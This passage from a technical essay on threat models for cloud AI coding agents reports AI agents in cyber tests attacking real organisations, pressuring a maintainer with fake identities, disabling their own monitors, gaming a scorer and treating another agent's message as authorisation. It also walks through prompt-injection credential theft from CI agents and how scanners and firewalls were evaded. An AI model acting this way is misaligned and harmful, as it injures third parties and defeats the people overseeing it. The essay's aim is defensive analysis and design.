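OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

Four runs involved Opus 4.7 and a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target. The model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company. The model took the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

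Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, both believed the environment had no internet connection, and the models were told this in the prompt. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later, in late July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

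The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued, Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and the research model, the newest of the three, eventually stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases and regards them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Irregular's environment was a shared weak point. In a statement on outside tests, OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. The model was running in a misconfigured Irregular environment.

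### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In late July it tested seven models on simulated networks, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in ten of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

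In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but notes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

The agents ran in VMs, and none tried to break out. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had assumed they wouldn't use it against anyone. It says this was a reasonable risk with earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't reconsider soon enough. The developers' classifiers were off, and nobody had built live monitoring for the test. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

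The VM did its job here and made little difference, because the internet connection was part of the design.

### Whether cyber tests say anything about coding work

One could object to using these incidents as evidence because they came from cyber tests rather than ordinary coding. The agents were told to attack something, the safeguards were off, and some of the environments were misconfigured. Some tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

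In preliminary experiments with the same test, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt of its Codex product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic believes that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but the safeguards probably make some difference.

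However, a reduction of this size may not be enough when many agents are running. If one agent in 2,000 still looked for a way out, a batch of 20,000 would include about ten that did. METR reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and that one agent's message board attracted over 50 others within hours.

The behaviour at OpenAI also began outside cyber testing. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It eventually tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a file it needed. A developer could easily give a coding agent a task with a missing file.

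Later reports also describe misconduct outside cyber tests, mostly with little or no damage. OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened monitoring during two internal coding jobs in October, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, while trying out tasks on random web pages, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam. In November, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

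The agents' belief that they were in a simulation may be a weaker excuse than it first seemed. In October, Anthropic published a review of Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test. Anthropic found it very difficult to steer the model away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling it that the developers were real, the Associated Press reports. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

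Misconfiguration also happens outside tests. PocketOS had a powerful token in a project file, and Amazon blamed misconfigured access for the Kiro outage. The cyber tests are strong evidence of what capable agents can do when a boundary has a gap and nobody is watching, but they don't reliably indicate how often coding agents will do it. AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

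### Many agents at once

A threat model for one agent can miss harm that requires two. Suppose one of the payments company's agents can read customer records in staging and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone. If both can write to the same package store, the first can leave the records there and the second can send them out, costing the company $100,000. The company's separate threat models for the two agents would not include this loss.

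Sharing also lets one agent's discovery spread to all the others. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated from each other, about one will find it on average. If they share a message board, there is still about a 70% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70), but then all 1,200 know it, so on average about 840 agents have a way out.

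At OpenAI, agents' discoveries also stayed on the message board after their runs ended, so limiting the length of each run did little to limit what the group could learn. METR describes agents with little budget left volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. It believes the group reached several milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

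An agent can also mistake another agent's message for permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it wasn't authorised to. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation. Anthropic warns of a related weakness in systems where a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. If the main agent trusts a sub-agent's report more than it would trust the raw text, hostile instructions in that text can gain authority when the sub-agent repeats them.

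An agent can use credentials exposed by another company's agent. In the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Working together also had drawbacks. Agents at OpenAI blocked one another's work, some refused to take part in the attack, and by 13 July the group had not found the general method it wanted for fooling the scorer. METR finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. A less capable group can also cause trouble, since the two payments agents could leak the records by each following a single hidden instruction.

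When a company runs several agents, a useful threat model treats as one unit everything that can exchange data, including through shared folders, caches and issue trackers. Giving each task its own data store would remove some of these channels but make it harder for agents to cooperate when a task requires it.

### From one company's loss to a catastrophe

In the payments example, all the harm falls on the payments company. An agent with an outside connection can also harm others who never chose to use it, as happened to Hugging Face. To cause a catastrophe, meaning society-wide harm, agents would have to reach systems that very many people depend on and do serious damage before anyone could stop them.

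The 2026 incidents support the first part of this route. Agents crossed from one company's systems into another's, shared what they found, and took over part of the infrastructure they ran on. Agents could reach many more victims through the software supply chain, because one package can run on thousands of machines. Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in about an hour before the registry's security system removed it.

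The evidence is much weaker for the rest. No investigation has linked these incidents to deaths, physical damage or the failure of an essential service. People regained control once they acted. OpenAI stopped the tests and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, although OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for days. Anthropic saw no sign in its three incidents that a model was pursuing its own goal, and OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to their attempts to pass a test. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to cause a catastrophe, though it could cause serious damage in the attempt.

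How alarming this is depends partly on the definition of loss of control. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for almost two weeks but could stop them once it understood what was happening. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper's summit that significant losses of control were already occurring and could easily occur in financial markets too. A threat model can reasonably include the financial-market case, though Russell described it only as a possibility.

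One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot" and writes that its models are reaching a level that could allow a real loss of control. These are informed opinions, but nobody has the data to calculate the probability of the later steps.

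OpenAI also expects criminals and other attackers to build such groups of agents deliberately. The agents would not need a harmful goal of their own, because the attackers would supply one. The attackers would also have no reason to stop them.

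## The threat model of a cloud coding agent, from task to deployment

Suppose the payments company moves its coding agent from the engineers' laptops to a cloud service. On a laptop, an agent with a shell can usually read whatever its user can, including other projects, saved passwords and private documents. In the cloud, it starts on a fresh machine with a copy of one repository. For example, OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in containers it manages, so the agent can't reach the user's computer or unrelated data. The agent therefore can't read a token forgotten in another project's folder, but it can still read one left in the repository it was given.

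The company now depends on the provider to keep different customers' data separate. Jha and colleagues describe several ways AI services can fail to do this. A shared search index may return a document without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. A model trained on several organisations' code may reproduce parts of it, including passwords. An audit they cite found that seven commercial providers shared prompt caches (stored work that speeds up similar requests) across users, which can reveal information about other people's requests. Jha and colleagues found no benchmark for such leaks on coding platforms, so it is hard to say how common they are there.

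A cloud agent also needs a stored token for the repository, because it has to fetch code and submit changes when no engineer is logged in. An attacker who breaks into a provider might get the tokens of many customers, rather than the one engineer's tokens they would get from a stolen laptop.

Finally, an event such as a new issue can start the agent while nobody is watching. An engineer who notices a strange command on a laptop can stop it within seconds. In the cloud, how quickly someone notices depends on alerts and on whoever responds to them.

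Whether moving the agent from a laptop to the cloud reduces the blast radius depends mainly on which credentials move with it. If the company copies the production password from the laptop to the cloud so that the agent can work as before, it keeps the old blast radius and adds the risks of running in the cloud.

### The five trust boundaries

The table lists what crosses each of Jha and colleagues' five trust boundaries and what the receiving side assumes about it. At the boundary between agent and model, "agent" means the harness.

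| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiving side assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human and agent | Requests and approvals | The request is what the person saw and meant |
| Agent and model | The context, and the model's output | The output serves the request |
| Agent and tool | Commands and their results | The task needs the command, and the result is true |
| Local and cloud | Code, data and credentials | The other side keeps them safe |
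| Agent and wider ecosystem | Packages and plug-ins | A package does what its description says |

Suppose the payments company publishes its code and accepts bug reports from the public. A stranger files a report with a hidden line recommending a package that the stranger has published in the package store. An engineer sees only the visible text and assigns the report to the agent. The harness passes the whole text to the model as the engineer's task, and the model outputs a command to install the package. The harness runs the command because it came from the model. As the package installs, it copies the repository token and sends it to the stranger.

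Checks of the engineer's right to assign the report and of the package's existence would have passed, because both were real. Nothing later tested the false assumption that the engineer had seen the whole request. If each of the five boundaries had an independent check that caught half of all harmful requests, about 3% would get through (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). If only the first boundary had such a check and the others accepted its result, 50% would get through.

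*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a real example from GitHub Actions, the service that runs CI and other automated jobs, called workflows, for repositories on GitHub. One of GitHub's official workflow templates sent the text of each new issue to a model for a summary, then inserted the summary directly into a shell command. A stranger who could influence the summary could also influence the command. In late February 2026, GitHub changed the template to pass the summary to the command as data, much like the fix for SQL injection. A stranger can still influence the summary, but the change works because the flaw was in how the template handled the model's output.

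### A task in eight steps

The table follows a task from the moment someone assigns it to the moment the changed code handles real payments.

| Step | Asset | Possible source of harm | Main boundary | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assignment | The power to start the agent | A stranger, or a colleague with few permissions | Human and agent | A limit on who can start a run | An authorised person who passes on a stranger's request |
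| 2. Reading the issue | The agent's instructions | Hidden or misleading text | Agent and model | Removal of hidden text and strangers' comments | Misleading text in plain view |
| 3. Environment set-up | Secrets used to fetch packages | A hostile package | Agent and ecosystem | Approved package versions, few secrets | An approved package that turns out to be hostile |
| 4. The agent's run | Everything the agent can reach | A mistake, an overeager action or an injection | Agent and tool | Sandbox, egress control, narrow credentials | Whatever the permitted tools and domains allow |
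| 5. Pull request | The repository, and any secrets in the change | Bad code or a leaked secret | Local and cloud | Access to one branch, automatic scans | Flaws and secrets that the scans don't recognise |
| 6. CI | The secrets that CI jobs hold | The agent's code, or text that another agent reads | Agent and tool | Approval before CI starts, no production secrets | A careless approval |
| 7. Review and merge | The main version of the code | A flaw that the reviewer misses | Human and agent | Approval by someone who didn't request the change | Flaws that nobody notices |
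| 8. Deployment | The live service and its records | The merged code | Local and cloud | A limited database account, a fast way to restore the old version | Damage done before anyone reacts |

The assignment and reading stages do no damage by themselves, but they determine who directs the later stages. GitHub lets only people with write access to a repository start its Copilot cloud agent there, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden characters and HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that readers don't see. A stranger can still put instructions in the visible text of an issue and wait for someone with write access to assign it to the agent.

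Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this indirect triggering in *Comment and Control*. Besides hiding instructions, an attacker can post harmless text and change it after the authorised person has read it. A harness could prevent the swap by giving the agent the text as it stood when that person assigned the task.

During set-up, the cloud machine downloads the packages the project needs, and a package can run its own code as it installs. In Codex cloud, the machine has network access and any secrets the customer has configured at this stage. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. If a hidden instruction reaches the model during the run, there should therefore be no secret to steal and no way to send it out. A hostile package has a better chance of stealing secrets because it can run during set-up, when both the secrets and the network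 are available. It might also save a secret in an ordinary file, where the agent could find it later.

Packages and code from a reputable source can also be malicious. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories after hackers added malware to them. According to one group of researchers, the malware would steal credentials when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code.

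After Copilot writes its changes, GitHub scans them for known kinds of security flaws, new packages with reported problems, and exposed secrets. In June 2026, GitHub extended these checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). These scans would probably miss a fix that passes the tests but rounds every refund the wrong way.

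GitHub requires a person to review and merge Copilot's pull requests, and the person who requested the work can't approve it. Without this second rule, an engineer could ask the agent for a change and approve it alone, even at a company that requires two people to agree on every change.

### Harm before review

An agent that can only open pull requests can still do harm before a person approves its changes. It has already run commands by the time the pull request appears, and CI may run its code before anyone reads it. If the CI jobs have access to a production password, a new test can use it to delete records.

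GitHub's default addresses the CI risk by not running workflows on Copilot's changes until someone with write access approves them. But a company can turn this off to save time, and an engineer in a hurry can approve without reading the changes.

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), ThreatCluster's reproduction of an April 2026 post by the security researcher Aonan Guan, shows that agents inside CI can cause harm even earlier. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title. An Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws read the title as part of its task, ran commands, and published the repository's credentials as one of its findings. With researchers from Johns Hopkins University, Guan obtained a key from Google's Gemini agent in a similar way, through an issue and its comments. These agents can start automatically when a pull request or comment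 arrives, so they can leak credentials before anyone has read it.

Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent needed a person to assign the agent an issue containing hidden instructions. GitHub had added three protections against theft, but none of them stopped the attack. GitHub withheld secrets from the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A scanner checked the agent's changes for secrets, but didn't recognise them when encoded. A firewall limited outside connections, but had to allow connections to GitHub itself. The agent put the encoded credentials into its pull request, where the attacker could read them, so reviewing the pull request afterwards would have been too late.

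Guan demonstrated the method but doesn't report that anyone had used it to steal from a real project. He also notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows triggered by an outsider's pull request from their own copy of a repository. Some projects override this default, and the attacks through issues don't start with a pull request.

Fendley and colleagues then measured how widespread the weakness is. Their program works out whether an outsider's text can reach an agent in a workflow, how the text changes on the way, and what the agent can do. It then writes an attack and refines it until the attack works. They report 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, for example to steal credentials. The workflows used 15 popular components, including official ones for Claude Code and Gemini. The figure doesn't show how many of these workflows have been attacked.

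The fixes so far are mostly narrow. Anthropic blocked the command Guan used to find the credentials, but he points out that another command can read the same data. *GitInject* (2026) describes a setting that stops a workflow from saving its repository token on disk, which prevents one kind of theft but leaves other credentials exposed. Restricting who can start the agent is a broader fix, though it doesn't help if an authorised person passes on a stranger's text. Guan recommends giving each agent only the tools, secrets and network access its job requires. GitHub called the weakness he found in Copilot a known "architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further.

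Some users may not know they need to update. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid Guan for his findings but published no security advisories.

An agent that only opens pull requests is therefore safe before review only if its run can't do much damage, its pull request can't reveal a secret, and CI holds nothing worth stealing. From review onward, safety depends on the reviewer. In the study of Copilot pull requests described earlier, about one in six were merged with no visible human contribution after the task was set.

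### When the agent is a teammate

An agent on a laptop normally works with one person. A company that treats its cloud agent as a teammate may let several people instruct it, connect it to shared channels, let it keep notes between tasks, and have it start some work on a schedule.

When several people are involved in a task, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply. Enggist's *How GitHub’s agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, a copy of a GitHub post, gives the example of an issue that one person files and another assigns to Copilot. GitHub's documentation lists the person who assigned the work as co-author of the agent's changes. ZenML's *Agentic security principles for AI powered development tools* summarises two related GitHub rules: attribute each action to both the agent and the person who started it, and take context only from authorised users.

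Under a stricter rule, the agent could do something only if everyone whose text it had read was allowed to do it. But the agent would then lose access to anything private after reading one sentence from a stranger, and bug reports would be of little use. GitHub instead limits who can start the agent and comment on its work. This treats everyone with write access alike, so an intern who can edit the repository but can't use staging could still direct an agent that holds the staging password.

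Suppose the payments company adds such an agent to a chat channel with 40 members, and the intern asks it why a test fails. The agent looks up a real customer's record in staging and pastes it into the channel. Delegated permissions would prevent this, since the intern has no access to staging. But if a senior engineer with access to staging asks the same question, the lookup is legitimate, and the intern can still read the answer in the channel.

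Checking the person who asks is therefore not enough when other people can read the reply. Let A be the data the agent can read, U the data the requester can read, and Rᵢ the data that reader i can read. The reply should contain only data in

A ∩ U ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Anyone can read a public comment, so an agent may include only public data in one. It could instead answer the engineer in a private message.

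Noma Security demonstrated a leak of this kind, called GitLost, in July 2026. According to Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, an agent followed instructions in a public issue. The agent could read other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. It had all three parts of the lethal trifecta even though it could write little more than a comment.

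Memory lets one person's text affect another person's task. A note that the agent saves while working for the intern could mislead the agent a month later, when the senior engineer assigns a repair. Jha and colleagues point out that a plausible but insecure code example can be enough, so the note doesn't have to be an instruction. They describe an experiment in which ordinary conversations planted malicious records that an agent later retrieved for unrelated tasks. They also found that existing defences check notes when an agent saves them, but don't recheck them later or let anyone restore an earlier version of the memory. A company could at least record who contributed each note, so it can remove everything from a compromised account.

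GitHub also lets people create automations that start Copilot on a schedule or after an event. By default, these ignore events caused by anyone without write access. The person who creates an automation chooses its tools but can't approve its pull requests. Workflows on those pull requests must wait for a person's approval. Without that requirement, one automation's pull request could trigger another automation. GitHub attributes the work to the creator, which helps investigators, but the creator may not know what the agent did.

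### How three designs compare

Codex cloud and Copilot cloud agent are ready-made coding agents. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a company build its own automations that run an agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot inside GitHub Actions. The table shows their usual protections.

| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network during the run | Off, unless the customer turns it on | Limited by a firewall that the customer can change or disable | Limited to a list of allowed domains |
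| Secrets during the run | Removed after set-up | Withheld from the shell, but present elsewhere on the machine in Guan's test | Login tokens kept outside the agent's container |
| Where the agent can write | Its own container | One branch of the repository | A holding area, from which a separate job makes approved changes |
| Review of the result | OpenAI advises users to review it like any pull request | A person has to review and merge it | Automatic checks come first, and a pull request still needs a merge |

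Codex cloud has the simplest protection during the run, because an offline agent cannot send data out directly. However, a task that needs a new package halfway through will fail unless the customer allows some access. OpenAI lets customers allow either a list of domains or the whole internet, so two companies using Codex cloud may have very different blast radii.

Copilot's main strength is that it can push to only one branch. If it's working on an existing pull request, it uses that pull request's branch, and otherwise it gets a new one. This limit protects the main version of the code, but it doesn't protect credentials elsewhere on the agent's machine, as Guan showed by extracting a GitHub token.

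In *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub explains that Agentic Workflows starts from the more pessimistic assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. Programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job all trust one another, which GitHub says is convenient for predictable automation but can create a large blast radius when one of them is an agent.

They therefore put the agent in its own container and keep the login tokens for the model and other tools in separate ones. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it. To open a pull request or post a comment, it leaves a request in the holding area. After it finishes, fixed rules check the type and number of changes it requested, and remove secrets and suspicious links. For instance, a company might allow at most three pull requests per run so that a faulty agent can't open hundreds.

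GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds a second AI agent that checks the first agent's requests for leaked secrets and malicious code before they leave the holding area. The second agent can block requests but has no write permission. By default, both agents use the same AI engine, so text that misleads one might also mislead the other.

GitHub acknowledges that this staged process can't correct permissions that were too broad from the start. That is roughly what happened in GitLost, where someone had allowed one workflow to read private repositories and post in public. The design also makes the agent less useful. Coding agents need compilers and other programs, and GitHub makes many of these available by letting the agent read selected parts of the machine outside its container.

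In theory, Agentic Workflows provides the tightest control over what leaves the agent's environment, and Codex cloud has the tightest default network restrictions. A company loses either advantage if it opens the network or gives the agent a broad token, so it has to compare its own settings as well as the products.

### Logging and response at OpenAI

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use Codex. OpenAI allows connections to expected domains, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It lets engineers run common harmless commands without interruption, while dangerous commands need approval or are blocked. Administrators set the main limits, which individual users can't remove.

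Ordinary security software can report that a program started or a file changed, but not why. OpenAI therefore also records the user's request, the approval decisions, the results of the agent's tool calls, and any connections that its network rules allowed or blocked. When the security software reports that Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent examines these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The team decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake, or did something that needs a response.

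The payments company could use such records to tell whether an engineer asked for a deletion or the coding agent went beyond a request to tidy up, and to find every task in which the agent read the same malicious issue. However, the AI agent that examines the records is not a secure barrier, because it may read text an attacker wrote.

Logging reduces damage during an incident only if it triggers a response. In the earlier example of an error that costs $500 an hour, an alert that nobody reads for six hours allows about $3,000 of damage, while one that automatically withdraws the agent's change after five minutes limits the damage to about $42. OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly its team responds.

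Other companies that install Codex have to turn on the export of these logs, which is off by default, and the export hides the text of users' requests unless they choose to include it. OpenAI includes that text in its own logs but advises customers to do so only if their policies allow it, since requests can contain source code and sensitive data. The administrators' limits described above cover only Codex on staff computers, so a company that uses Codex cloud needs to restrict its cloud environments separately.

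GitHub stores part of the record in the code's history. Each commit by Copilot includes the name of the person who requested it, a signature that shows nobody has altered it, and a link to the log of the agent's session. An engineer who discovers a bad commit months later can therefore trace it to the task.

### The payments agent from task to deployment

The table compares two ways the payments company could set up its cloud agent. The costs are invented, as before. A leak from staging exposes 2,000 customers and costs $100,000. The production database holds 20,000 customers, including those 2,000, so a full leak costs $1,000,000. In both setups, the bank pays only accounts that a person has registered, which prevents the agent from sending the company's money to a thief. Each figure in the table is the largest possible total loss by the end of that step.

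| Step | Narrow configuration | Worst loss so far | Broad configuration | Worst loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assignment | Only engineers can start the agent | $0 | Anyone who opens an issue can start it | $0 |
| 2. Reading the issue | The agent reads only text an engineer has checked | $0 | It reads everyone's text, including hidden text | $0 |
| 3. Environment set-up | Approved packages and a temporary test database | $200 | Any package, with the staging password and open internet access | $109,700 |
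| 4. The agent's run | Offline, with only the test database | $200 | The staging password and open internet access | $109,700 |
| 5. Pull request | One branch, and CI waits for an engineer | $200 | One branch, and CI starts at once | $109,700 |
| 6. CI | Offline, with only the test database | $200 | The production password and open internet access | $1,405,700 |
| 7. Review and merge | A second engineer has to approve | $200 | The person who requested the change can approve it | $1,405,700 |
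| 8. Deployment | The new code can read and delete production records | $1,396,200 | The new code can read and delete production records | $1,405,700 |

The production password in CI accounts for most of the damage that the agent can do before review. Removing it reduces the worst loss at that stage from $1,405,700 to $109,700, a bigger reduction than any other change to the agent's credentials. Removing the staging password instead would reduce the worst loss by only $9,600. Making CI wait for an engineer would also reduce the worst loss before review to $109,700, but only if the engineer reads the code before approving the run.

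Deployment almost eliminates the difference between the two configurations. The figures in the earlier tables were much lower because they were based on the assumption that a reviewer would catch any harmful code. Without that assumption, even an agent that never holds a production password can reach production, because the company eventually runs its code there.

The narrow configuration still makes a disaster much less likely. Suppose the agent writes code that would delete and leak the production records once in 10,000 tasks. In the broad configuration, CI runs the code without review, and the company loses $1,405,700. In the narrow one, the code runs only if two engineers both miss the problem. If each independently catches nine in ten such changes, the expected loss is about $14,000. If each catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked at approval prompts,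 it is about $1,042,000. Reviewing code is a different task from answering prompts, but the company should know how carefully its engineers review code before relying on them.

To reduce the worst loss after deployment, the company has to limit the payments service itself. If the service's database account could not delete or overwrite records, the company would avoid most of the $396,000 that a deletion costs. The possible $1,000,000 leak is harder to prevent because the service needs to read customers' records. The company could restrict where the service sends data and how many records it can read in an hour. These limits would also apply to code written by the company's engineers.
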